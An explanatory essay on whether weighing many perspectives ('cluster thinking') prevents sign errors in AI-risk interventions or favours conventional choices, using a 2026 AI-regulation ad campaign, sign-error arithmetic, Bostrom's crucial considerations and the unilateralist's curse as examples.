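# Does weighing many perspectives prevent sign errors about AI interventions, or favour conventional choices?

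## Two ways of weighing arguments, and what a sign error is

People who fund or do work on AI risk often cannot tell whether an action will help or do harm. One way to decide is to judge the action from many separate angles and give little weight to any uncertain angle. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, named this approach "cluster thinking" in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Its defenders believe it keeps people from harmful actions that rest on a single mistaken argument, while its critics believe it mostly leads people back to what those around them already accept.

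One example is the decision whether to fund a public campaign about AI risk. On 9 February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched a campaign called Protect What's Human. It has a budget of up to $8 million and starts in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). Combs (2026, *'Protect what's human'*) describes two of the advertisements. In one, the question is whether the next generation will grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates. The other is a tribute to the hands that built America and ends with a call to regulate AI. The lines he quotes are about family and work, and none mentions extinction.

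Those who spend this money hope that legislators will respond to voters. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, interviewed in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, expects Congress to deal with AI one way or another, and expects whichever organised constituencies turn up to shape the result. Money does buy an audience. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Audiences may also be persuadable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a Harvard discussion of a book on AI extinction. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, and among those who knew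 little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. But these people had chosen to spend an evening on the topic, and people who see a 60-second advertisement in Iowa may respond quite differently.

The same campaign could also set back the cause it is meant to serve. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues this from the defeat of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike down. He thinks they did so because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If AI safety donors had been paying to stir up that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed all of it as manufactured. He also expects a mass movement to drift towards more popular causes, such as jobs or dislike of technology companies, and to damage sober policy experts' credibility by association. He concludes that a movement is "quite likely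 to do more harm than good". The moratorium vote is one case, and nobody can rerun it with a paid campaign beforehand, so his conclusion is more a judgement about politics than a finding, as is the view that the campaign would help.

### Sign errors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, explains the sign of a thing with the question "Do we want more or less of it?" A *sign error* is judging an action beneficial when it is harmful in expectation, or the reverse. "In expectation" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Its expected value is 6 minus 8, or −2. Someone who funds it because it will probably go well has made a sign error, even if it does go well.

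There are two ways to act on such a mistake. A funder who pays for a harmful campaign makes an *error of commission*. A funder who passes over a beneficial campaign, believing it harmful, makes an *error of omission*. (Turning it down because the money would do more good elsewhere is no sign error at all.)

A method can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. A foundation that funds nothing never makes an error of commission, but it misses every beneficial project. Suppose instead that it receives twenty proposals, twelve beneficial and eight harmful. If it funds only those that nearly all of its advisers endorse, it might fund four, all beneficial, and miss eight good ones. If one enthusiastic adviser is enough, it might fund seventeen, six of them harmful, and miss only one good one. The strict rule makes eight errors and the loose rule seven, but choosing between them depends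 mostly on how much damage the six harmful projects would do compared with how much good the foundation would forgo under the strict rule. The claim that a method "prevents sign errors" is therefore incomplete without the kind of error it prevents and the size of the errors that remain.

Sign errors are a realistic worry in this field. Karnofsky works on AI safety and thinks the work is important, but he rates the confidence one can have in its sign as "worse than 51⁄49", in remarks reproduced in *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*. He expects the odds to move closer to even as one learns of more considerations.

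### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In what Karnofsky calls *sequence thinking*, a decision-maker relies on one model of the world. They break the choice into key questions, make a best guess on each, and accept whatever conclusion follows. In *cluster thinking*, they consider what each of several perspectives implies and weigh the conclusions against one another, limiting the influence of uncertain perspectives. A *perspective* can be any separate way of judging an action, such as an explicit model, a track record, expert opinion, a moral rule, or something as crude as a plan's resemblance to plans that ended badly.

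The example in the GiveWell post compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to make space colonisation likelier. The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for each, then reduces the estimates to account for doubt. Halving the vaccination estimate for optimistic evidence, and again for organisational weakness, leaves a quarter of it. Successive cuts of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% leave one part in 8,000 of the space estimate. Space still wins because the number of future lives at stake was so large. Given the same facts, the cluster thinker counts the space charity's higher estimate as a weak point in its favour, since it rests on guesses. She puts more trust in expert opinion, the record of similar charities and the quality of the organisation, which all favour vaccination, so she gives to the vaccination charity.

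The $8 million campaign can be assessed in the same way, using invented figures. A sequence thinker might suppose that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing about a serious federal safety law that would otherwise fail, and that such a law would lower the probability of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 80,000 lives saved in expectation, at $100 each. But the campaign might also backfire and prevent such a law from passing when it otherwise would have. If the chance of that is 1 in 2,000, the expected loss is 40,000 lives and the campaign is still a bargain. If the chance is 1 in 500, the expected loss is 160,000 lives and the campaign does great harm in expectation. Nobody knows which of those two chances is nearer the truth, and the sign of the campaign's expected effect depends on it. The sequence thinker picks the one that seems likelier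 and acts on the result.

A cluster thinker would treat that whole calculation as a single perspective, see how easily its conclusion flips, and give it little weight alongside others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) contends that talking to people directly about existential risk will not build the civil society movement that its proponents want, which counts against a campaign about extinction but not one about jobs and children. The record of earlier movements is mixed. Transformer points to climate activism, which grew from worried scientists into a global issue, while Leicht cites research showing that vocal activists can help moderates if the two groups look clearly distinct, but doubts that they would here. Specialists also disagree, and a moral rule against winning people over with reasons that are not one's own would count against advertisements about work from a funder whose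 real fear is extinction. After weighing these perspectives, she would probably decline the national campaign and perhaps fund something narrower, such as a group that speaks for one constituency. Another cluster thinker could weigh them differently and fund the whole campaign. Karnofsky concedes that the method is hard to describe or model explicitly, which makes it hard in a case like this to tell whether someone has weighed the perspectives well or just reached a convenient conclusion.

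### Robustness, the weight limit and regression to normality

Each perspective is weighted by its *robustness*, which is how likely its conclusion is to survive more information and better models. Two claims can be equally probable but differ in robustness. Further study might well change a 50% estimate that a charity will fail for some unforeseen reason, but it would not change a 50% estimate that a coin will land heads. An estimate can also be precise without being robust, like the figure of $100 per life, which would not survive a few hours of scrutiny.

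The *weight limit* (Karnofsky's word is "sandboxing") is the rule that an uncertain perspective may influence a decision only so much, however large the stakes it implies. In the GiveWell post, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. Suppose the campaign's backer decides to count future generations and multiplies the benefit by a million. This can outweigh everything else for a sequence thinker, but it changes nothing for a cluster thinker, because the perspective had already reached its limit. The rule applies equally to claims of harm, so it also limits the weight of a speculative argument that the campaign would be a million times worse than it looks. Karnofsky adds that limiting an argument's weight does not mean assigning it a tiny probability. A cluster thinker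 may believe that the argument is quite possibly right and still not let it determine the decision.

*Regression to normality* is the further requirement that stranger conclusions have stronger support. Karnofsky calls it "often (though not necessarily)" associated with cluster thinking, and much of the dispute is about whether the two can be separated. He suggests modelling it as one more perspective, which holds that conventional wisdom is correct and that what seems normal is good. If this perspective is optional, a person could limit the weight of shaky arguments without favouring convention, and the charge of conventionality would apply to the added perspective rather than to cluster thinking itself. But its influence may be hard to remove, because the perspectives that a cluster thinker usually finds robust are expert opinion and the record of similar past efforts, and both consist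 largely of what people have already tried and approved. Someone who dropped the conventional-wisdom perspective might still give much of that wisdom weight by relying on those two.

### Crucial considerations

Bostrom describes a hiker with a map and a compass who adjusts her course and works out how much water she can pour away to lighten her load. She then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle could be pointing in any direction and her careful adjustments are worthless. A *crucial consideration* is an argument or fact, like the loose magnet, that would overturn the conclusion we would otherwise reach about what to do. In his slides for the talk, Bostrom defines a *deliberation ladder* as a sequence of crucial considerations about the same broad goal, each of which reverses the conclusion drawn from the one before.

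At least one consideration could make the campaign harmful. The AI safety community long kept its work quiet, according to Transformer, partly for fear that public attention would set off a race to build superintelligence, and Bostrom's 2014 book warning of the danger helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. If alarm draws new developers into the field, a more effective campaign does more harm, and a funder who picks a better advertising agency makes the outcome worse. This argument may have lost most of its force by 2026, because the race has long been under way, but that reply might itself be one more in a series of considerations that each reverse the conclusion.

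The compass story counts less against cluster thinking than it seems to, because the hiker can see that the magnet is loose. That makes the consideration robust, so a weight limit would not restrict it. The harder cases are considerations that would be decisive if true but that nobody can check. A weight limit prevents these from overturning a conclusion, and the two sides disagree about whether that is a protection or a defect.

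### Conventional for whom

A *conventional choice* is the option that a particular group already treats as normal, so the term means little unless we know which group. The groups that matter here are the public, the AI industry and the AI safety community.

Support for regulating AI is ordinary among the American public. An October 2025 Gallup poll, which *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites, found that 80% want rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows. But the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, according to research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Inquirer also describes political committees with backing from Meta and OpenAI that call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress, so that part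 of the industry sees a campaign for regulation as an attack on normal business. In the safety community, the norm has changed. For a decade its donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into persuading elite institutions, and mass advertising would have seemed odd. By October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit at the centre of that community, was backing a campaign in which online creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers call for an international slowdown.

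A funder who regresses to normality therefore gets a different answer depending on whose normality she uses, and a different answer again two years later. The conventional choice is also sometimes to act. *Status quo bias* is a preference for the present state of affairs because it is the present state. A funder without that bias can be eager for change and still choose only the kinds of change her colleagues already approve of.

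A *shared bias* is an error that pushes several perspectives the same way, so adding more perspectives with the same bias does not cancel it. For example, five advisers who learned the subject from the same few essays may be little more informative than one. *Unawareness* means not having thought of some possibilities, or understanding them only in rough outline. Someone in 2014 could have feared an AI race, for instance, without being able to picture the companies that would compete in it.

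There are four main positions on this question. One is that weighing many perspectives, and limiting the influence of uncertain ones, prevents sign errors, especially errors of commission, because no single faulty argument can determine a decision. Critics answer that the practice favours whatever the relevant group already accepts, excludes the one argument that should settle the question, and helps little when the perspectives share a bias. Karnofsky follows single arguments to their conclusions when exploring a question, but weighs many perspectives when he has to choose. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, doubts that anyone can weigh the harms against the benefits precisely enough to determine an intervention's sign without an arbitrary judgement.

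## The case that weighing many perspectives prevents sign errors

Karnofsky makes most of this case in the GiveWell post. He claims that cluster thinking produces better decisions, which does not require truer beliefs. For example, the cluster thinker who chose the vaccination charity never had to work out what space colonisation is worth. His arguments mostly concern errors of commission, and much of the argument that cluster thinking helps prevent errors of omission comes from other writers.

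### Long chains of reasoning

One bad estimate can ruin a long calculation, however careful the others are. Karnofsky's example is the economist Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Hanson lists ten propositions that together imply one should sign up, and gives each a probability between 50% and 80%. If every probability is 65%, the chance that all ten hold is 0.65^10, or about 1.3%, which might justify the price for someone who values a second life highly enough. But if one of the ten deserves a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to about 2 in 10 million and signing up is a waste of money. The same thing happens if Hanson has overlooked an eleventh condition that is very unlikely to hold.

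Such mistakes tend to go in one direction. When a benefit depends on several conditions, anyone who forgets one overestimates the benefit, because an extra condition can only lower the probability. For example, the funder who expected the $8 million campaign to save a life for every $100 forgot that a later Congress could repeal the law. Karnofsky concludes that correcting these mistakes will more often send people back towards tried and tested behaviour than away from it, so a method that keeps such calculations from deciding the matter mainly prevents errors of commission. This holds only if people forget conditions more often than they forget additional ways for a plan to succeed, which would raise its value. That seems likely for someone promoting a plan, who has usually looked hard for ways it could work, but less likely for someone looking for reasons to reject it.

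Arguments against acting can also be long chains. Paid campaigning would discredit AI safety in the way Leicht fears only if opponents found out who paid, legislators cared, and those legislators then dismissed voters' genuine concern too. In *Beware brittle arguments*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) discusses similar objections to things that are generally good, such as the objection that economic growth might increase meat consumption or accidents. He considers these objections usually too weak to reverse the general verdict, because they depend on several uncertain propositions and pick out particular drawbacks. He adds that good developments tend to promote one another, so the effect of any one of them is probably close to the average. This reasoning protects against errors of omission, in which someone rejects a beneficial action because of a clever objection. But it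 requires a general verdict to start from. Most people agree that economic growth has been good, while there is no comparable agreement about mass campaigns on AI risk.

Trevor Levin described another kind of omission in a short post on the forum LessWrong. At an Effective Altruism Global conference, he met many people who doubted the value of a specific policy or technical success because it would not matter without some other, harder success. Levin thought the harder success may well never happen and the smaller one could still matter a great deal. He described this as roughly a disagreement between sequence thinking and cluster thinking.

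One reader could not see why a sequence thinker would disagree with Levin. Levin had described a way for the smaller success to do good, and a single model can include that. Suppose a law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies would be worth 100 units if countries also agreed a treaty, which has a 10% chance of happening. Passing the law requires concessions that do 15 units of harm. If the law is useless without the treaty, its expected value is 10 minus 15, or −5. If it would do 20 units of good when no treaty is agreed, that adds 90% of 20, or 18, and the value becomes +13. The sign changes within a single model, without any weighing of separate perspectives.

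The reply was that sequence thinkers can build the better model but tend to include too few causal links, so they wrongly treat some steps as necessary and others as useless. The sceptical reader answered that Karnofsky's distinction is about how people combine conclusions, not how many mechanisms they notice, and suspected that any claim about sequence thinkers' record would come mostly from "vibes". The sceptic's argument is stronger, because a fuller model corrected the error. But nobody mentioned that a cluster thinker could support the law because partial laws have done good in other industries, even if she had never thought of how this one would help.

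### Adding up weak arguments

A funder who gives no shaky argument much weight needs some way to reach a conclusion from several of them. *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument* (Sinick, 2013) describes one. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training who once worked at GiveWell, used to look for a single strong argument on each important question, including whether donors should focus on AI risk. But his views kept swinging as new evidence came in. He noticed that new evidence confirmed other people's views more often than his own, and came to think they were relying on many independent weak arguments.

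His example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises a student's expected earnings. He gives six arguments for it, including the higher pay of people with such degrees, the demand for quantitative skills in finance and software, and conventional wisdom. Each has a reasonable counterargument. If every counterargument has a 50% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that all six succeed is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. Because some of them overlap, he puts his confidence in the claim at only about 90%.

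The 1.6% is the chance that all six arguments fail, not the chance that the claim is false, since one surviving weak argument might not be enough to establish it. With Hanson's ten propositions, a single failure defeats the argument, whereas here five of the six arguments can fail and still leave some reason to believe the conclusion. This holds whether the arguments favour acting or refraining, so weighing many arguments should reduce both kinds of sign error, provided that the arguments really are independent.

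Karnofsky supports combining perspectives by pointing to how forecasters work. He writes that successful prediction systems in finance and politics generally combine several models and keep any one from dominating. If one component of such a system disagreed with the rest by a factor of ten billion, its designers would look for a coding error. He quotes the election forecaster Nate Silver, who worries whenever his forecasts differ radically from those of his competitors. In *Common sense as a prior*, Nick Beckstead, another former GiveWell employee, cites research on forecasting that he says he has not examined closely. A 1989 review found that combining forecasts substantially improves accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, got its lowest errors by averaging people's probabilities and then moving the result further from 50%. That last step suggests that when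 separate forecasters agree, one should be more confident than their average.

This is the defenders' best evidence, but it comes from questions whose answers forecasters eventually learn, such as who won an election. A funder may never learn whether a campaign did more good than harm. The forecasts are also probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, so a single forecaster can move the average only so far. The weight limit restrains claims about how much is at stake, which have no maximum. Research on averaging probabilities therefore offers little guidance on whether to ignore a claim that one outcome is a million times as important as another.

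Karnofsky also thinks that cluster thinking gives people more reason to keep learning. Sequence thinkers tend to argue about the few numbers that dominate their model, such as the value of space colonisation, and these are often the hardest to learn about. An advocate who has to persuade cluster thinkers must strengthen the evidence instead. That work should expose some sign errors of either kind before anyone acts on them. Karnofsky expects most readers to find this his least convincing argument, and he has trouble giving examples.

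### One's own judgement and other people's

Karnofsky asks what a drunk man should do if a chain of reasoning persuades him that jumping from a height has a high expected value. Suppose he expects 1,000 units of good and, knowing he is drunk, reduces the figure by 90%. That leaves 100, so he jumps. His correction was no more reliable than his estimate, because he was drunk when he chose it. A weight limit would let his ordinary reluctance to jump prevail whatever number he came up with. He would still have to recognise the argument as uncertain, but that is easier than choosing the right discount.

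The example is about errors of commission, and it applies to funders only to the extent that they resemble the drunk man. Karnofsky accepts that the analogy weakens as one's own judgement improves relative to other people's, but he warns that people easily overrate themselves. A donor who has spent ten years on a cause and staked most of her reputation on it may also have impaired judgement, in a way that is harder to notice than drunkenness.

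Beckstead's more general remedy for unreliable judgement is to believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He calls these people's standards "elite common sense" and uses them as a *prior*, the starting point for beliefs that one then revises as evidence comes in. As a rough guide, he suggests including the top 10% of people with an education equivalent to the Ivy League's. They should be people whom many others would recognise as trustworthy, because those who impress us personally often share our blind spots. For the same reason, he thinks the LessWrong and effective altruism communities almost certainly have biases, and that his readers should not be highly confident in many of their more unusual views.

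A funder considering the AI campaign who followed this advice would consult people beyond her colleagues. She might show her evidence to former legislators, campaign managers and business leaders, and see whether they came to agree with her. Beckstead stresses that she has to convince them, which is harder than winning the argument. The world's cleverest creationist could beat an ordinary student in a debate about evolution, but the student should hardly change his mind. The test can reveal either kind of sign error, since outsiders might also think a campaign is sensible when her own community considers it reckless.

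Beckstead admits that elite common sense is often wrong, but he thinks the question is how reliable it is compared with one's own judgement. He likens it to financial markets, which often misprice assets and are still hard to beat. Karnofsky also uses the market comparison, arguing that an amateur who picks stocks should assume that his opinions are worth nothing, however good his reasons look. In the same way, he thinks people who know little about a subject should distrust any departure from the status quo that their reasoning recommends, though they have less reason to defer as they learn more.

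The comparison makes AI grantmaking look more efficient than it is. An investor who spots a mispriced stock can make money by trading on it, which helps correct the price, but a donor who spots a neglected project gains nothing personally by funding it, and few people are looking for such projects. Beckstead gives common sense less weight where people have little incentive to be accurate, as when the risks and rewards lie far in the future. But he would still want evidence that someone who disagrees with common sense has tried harder to get the answer right.

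Karnofsky, Sinick and Beckstead all worked at GiveWell, and Beckstead writes that many of his ideas ultimately derive from Karnofsky's. Their support for cluster thinking therefore does not count as three independent endorsements.

### Harmful means and unforeseen effects

People sometimes justify doing obvious harm now by pointing to a large benefit later. Karnofsky attributes various episodes of violent fanaticism to this kind of reasoning, in which one overriding goal justified breaking every other principle. He doesn't rule out such trade-offs, but he thinks that the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends must be, and that a larger claimed benefit can't make up for a less robust case. A sequence thinker can always justify a worse act by supposing a bigger benefit. Limiting the weight any one perspective can carry prevents this. However, fanatics can be convinced that their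 theory is robust, and Karnofsky calls cluster thinking "far from a complete defense".

This argument is about errors of commission, and it is strongest when the harm is much clearer than the benefit. For example, it applies well to a funder tempted to exaggerate research findings to get an AI law passed, because the dishonesty is certain but the law might not pass. The argument has little bearing on whether to run an honest advertising campaign for the law, because the possible backlash is as speculative as the law's passage.

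Effects that nobody has thought of may matter more than those people have identified. Karnofsky expects them to account for most of the impact of charitable donations. A calculation cannot include them directly, but he believes rules of thumb often predict whether they will be good or bad. It seems to him that following ordinary morality brings unexpected benefits and violating it brings unexpected harm, and that expert opinion often indicates which side the arguments one has not yet heard will support. An expert may have forgotten most of the dozens of arguments she has heard about a proposal, but they still influence her verdict.

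Beckstead gives a good example of knowledge that people used but could not explain. In Java, people treated children with night blindness by dripping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes, and then fed them the rest of the liver. Night blindness can come from a lack of vitamin A, and liver is rich in it, so eating the liver was the cure, although nobody considered it part of the treatment. A visitor who kept the drops but stopped the meal would have made an error of commission that he could not have foreseen from any list of known effects.

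The Javanese remedy had persisted for centuries, and people had many chances to see whether children recovered. Advice about AI policy has existed for only a few years and has received very little feedback. Karnofsky supports his claim about unforeseen effects with his impression of how things tend to go, and it is hard to say how far that impression applies to a technology with so short a history. Ordinary morality has a longer record than the other guides he mentions, so the argument gives a stronger reason to avoid deception than to trust experts on the effects of a particular bill.

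### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also make too many harmful choices even when each member is careful. Suppose that 20 donors could each pay for a campaign that would do harm. They judge it independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can occur even if none of the donors is selfish or biased towards action.

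In the paper's model, each actor's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single actor has about a 16% chance of seeing the action as beneficial. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The actor with the highest estimate decides whether the action happens, and in a larger group the highest estimate tends to be further above the true value, even though the average tends to be closer to it. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin. Many others could have introduced European rabbits to Australia and had not, but in 1859 he released a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm.

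The same arithmetic applies to errors of omission. If a beneficial treaty needs the approval of 20 countries, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 64% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused.

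The paper is about groups, but its argument also applies to one person weighing many arguments. If a funder looks at 20 speculative projects and backs the one with the highest estimated value, she is likely to pick the one whose value she has overestimated most, just as the most optimistic donor decides for the group. Cluster thinking protects her in much the same way that consulting the other donors would protect the optimistic donor.

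"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that someone who could act or block an action alone, and who cares about the common good, should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's expected excess of errors. People can follow this principle by sharing their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They can also adjust their own estimates for the curse by asking what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has declined it. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, a lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero, while each of two actors should require an estimate of 0.54 and each of four should require 1. People can also keep their own opinion but defer to the group in what they do, for instance by holding a majority vote or imagining how one would turn out.

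None of this requires weighing separate perspectives. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that rational actors would adjust for the curse, contrary to the common belief that it afflicts any group of independent actors. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational actors can manage the curse even without communicating, but they doubt that people can do the calculation in practice. Their case for deference is therefore based on human limits, much like the defence of cluster thinking in the exchange over Levin's post.

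Conforming in this sense does not always mean doing what is conventional, since a majority of those able to act might favour something that the public finds bizarre. The result depends on who votes, and the paper points out that a vote among those capable of an action may leave out people who never developed the capability because they thought the action was a bad idea. The leaders of AI companies could easily make this mistake if they consulted only one another about whether to build a more powerful system, because people who thought such systems should not exist would rarely have founded a company to build them.

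The authors also consider the worry that their principle protects the status quo. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of American failure in Vietnam, and most others with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries, and the authors admit that the principle might not have improved history overall. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission as evidence against them.

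Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. This reply is weak because a few extreme successes could outweigh many small failures and make acting alone beneficial in expectation. They also suggest counting a wider group of voters, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to publish. Their best answer is that past societies suppressed independent action so strongly that the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so the curse may do more harm today. By this reasoning, a group that still discourages independent action would make more errors of omission if it adopted the principle. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, but they give no method for telling whether a particular group is too cautious or too bold.

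## The case that it favours conventional choices and misses decisive arguments

Critics of cluster thinking mostly worry that it leads people to pass over good actions, as groups that defer too much do. They argue that a funder who limits the weight of uncertain arguments will sometimes disregard a decisive one, and that the perspectives she relies on instead tend to favour whatever people already accept. Several critics raised these objections in the comments under Karnofsky's post in June 2014, and he answered most of them.

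### Arguments that should have settled the matter

Robert Wiblin, who later hosted the 80,000 Hours podcast, commented under the GiveWell post with a story about people who believe that the solar system is all there is. They compare a charity that makes space colonisation more likely with one that helps people but doesn't affect colonisation. Because the solar system is huge, the space charity scores 5 out of 5 for potential impact, but it loses once they count everything else. Then scientists discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, which makes the universe 10^22 times larger than anyone thought. The space charity already has the maximum score for potential impact, so the totals stay the same, say 11 against 15, and it still loses.

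Karnofsky replied that this reaction need not be wrong, and that an ideal reasoner who maximised expected value could easily react the same way. That depends on why the argument for the space charity is uncertain. If the charity is as likely to hinder colonisation as to help it, by the same amount, its expected effect is zero, and remains zero when the stakes are multiplied by 10^22. But if there is any reason to think that it helps slightly more than it hinders, the expected benefit has grown 10^22 times and the funder has ignored the increase. Karnofsky's reply is therefore much stronger when people don't know the sign of an action's effect than when they know the sign but not the size.

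Carl Shulman, another commenter, suspected that enormous gaps between causes often arise because people count the effects on future generations for one cause and leave them out for another. Vaccinating children, for example, may also affect whether humanity reaches the stars. He argued that if one makes the most ambitious case for each leading option, their expected values won't differ by ten orders of magnitude, though they may still differ in sign. This weakens Wiblin's example, because few real charities have no effect on the long-term future. Karnofsky agreed that the gaps would shrink, but thought the answer would still depend heavily on guesses about such indirect effects.

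Wiblin also conjectured more generally that cluster thinking probably improves the median outcome but may lower the average. A cluster thinker is less likely to fail because of one mistake in one calculation. When she does fail, it will often be because she gave too little weight to one insight that mattered far more than everything else, and those are the cases with the most at stake. A funder who judges 95 out of 100 grants correctly has still done badly if the other five mattered more than those 95 combined. Wiblin thought sequence thinking was risky too, because it leaves people open to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises such an enormous reward for your wallet that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify handing it over. But he worried more about people's insensitivity to scale, and wanted more sequence thinking.

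Karnofsky disagreed with the conjecture. He had meant his examples of the drunk man and of harmful means to show that sequence thinking leads to clearly irrational choices, not just ones that usually turn out badly. But those examples only show that acting on a huge estimate can be a mistake, and don't address Wiblin's concern that disregarding one can be a worse mistake.

Karnofsky also relied on a technical supplement, in which he combined several models of a decision mathematically. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt noticed that its worked example labelled medians as expected values, confusing the two things that Wiblin had contrasted. Karnofsky added a disclaimer and posted both the medians and the means. He maintained that making one model much more optimistic and more uncertain had little effect on the combined result by either measure, while Cotton-Barratt thought it had lowered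 the median and more than doubled the mean. The figures seem to support Karnofsky, because the only variant with a lower median (896 instead of 961) had almost the same mean as the original (5,310 instead of 5,289). However, the figures show only how his formula behaves, and Cotton-Barratt also doubted that it was the right way to combine models.

Beckstead broadly agreed with the post but wanted important arguments to count for more. Suppose refusing to do something would be weird, rude and against company policy, and your only reason to refuse is that you can imagine a way it would cause a nuclear meltdown. The drawbacks of refusing are certain and the meltdown is speculative, so someone who weighted reasons only by their certainty would go ahead. Beckstead wanted a procedure that would let him refuse. He similarly worried that an opera charity with great staff, high transparency and plenty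 of room for more money might score too well against a vaccination charity that was only average on those criteria.

Karnofsky replied that he meant certainty to set a maximum on an argument's weight, and that the stakes also matter. A very uncertain argument can matter only a little, a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and a highly certain one can matter overwhelmingly if the stakes are overwhelming. He thought this largely dealt with the opera charity example. It also seems to deal with the meltdown example, since the rudeness is certain but trivial, and even a small weight on the meltdown could exceed it.

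The case is harder if, by refusing, an engineer would lose her job and her company would lose a year's revenue. Those losses are certain and important, and Karnofsky kept the weight limit, under which a speculative meltdown might not outweigh them. Without the limit, he argued, decisions would again depend on a few uncertain numbers. The engineer could ask for time to find out whether the meltdown is possible, and give the danger more weight if it proved real. But an AI company that halts a project gives up something definite to avoid a disaster that its staff may be able to describe but not test for in advance.

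### Verdicts that keep reversing

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom used the example of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the molecular scale, to show how often one more argument can reverse a conclusion. Some of the reasoning comes from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

At first, it seems we should fund nanotechnology because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. But it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, so we should not. However, if the technology is possible, someone will almost certainly develop it eventually, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will develop it first, so we should fund it after all. But if the responsible people are already ahead, more money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare for its dangers, so we should not add funding.

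The fifth step is Drexler's argument that we should launch a massive development project as soon as we can. Hardly anyone is preparing for the dangers, and serious preparation will begin only when such a project is under way. A project that starts earlier starts from a lower level of technology and takes longer to finish, which leaves more time to prepare. The next step is that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) or ubiquitous surveillance might remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, but nanotechnology would not remove the dangers of either. We would have to face those other dangers at some point anyway, so we should oppose the funding and let nanotechnology come later. Finally, opposing the funding would antagonise scientists. A small group has little influence over national funding and could do more good by working with those scientists on safeguards, so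 we should not oppose it. Bostrom saw no reason to think the arguments ended there.

This is a problem for anyone who treats each argument as a separate perspective and adds them up. The third step is a reply to the second, and the fourth keeps most of the third but adds that the responsible people are already ahead. If the fourth step is correct, the third no longer supports more funding, and a funder who still counts it in favour is including an argument she has already answered. She needs to work out how the arguments affect one another, which is what sequence thinkers do.

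The arguments are just as much of a problem for a funder who acts fully on each one. If she had stopped at the fifth step, she would have put all her money into starting a massive project, which the sixth step suggests was harmful. Each argument seemed decisive when she met it. Bostrom himself recommends not acting hastily, especially in irreversible ways, and changing one's estimates by less than a new argument seems to require, because people keep discovering more such arguments. That is close to a weight limit, although he bases it on the expectation of further reversals and does not set a fixed maximum.

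His explanation for the reversals gives the critics a better argument. People seldom encounter reversals when pursuing ordinary goals such as health or a career, because billions of others have tried to live well and learnt from the results. Someone who cares about all future welfare is mostly concerned with things nobody has experienced. Cluster thinkers use expert opinion and common sense to limit the influence of speculative arguments, but on questions about the distant future, expert opinion and common sense may therefore be no more reliable than those arguments.

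Bostrom's other example is more ordinary. A secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list so that staff no longer have to enter every address by hand. The list costs almost nothing and makes everyone's work easier. But the main effect of a more efficient computer science department might be to bring advanced AI slightly sooner, and Bostrom thinks it would be better for AI to come somewhat later. The secretary may therefore have made the world worse in expectation.

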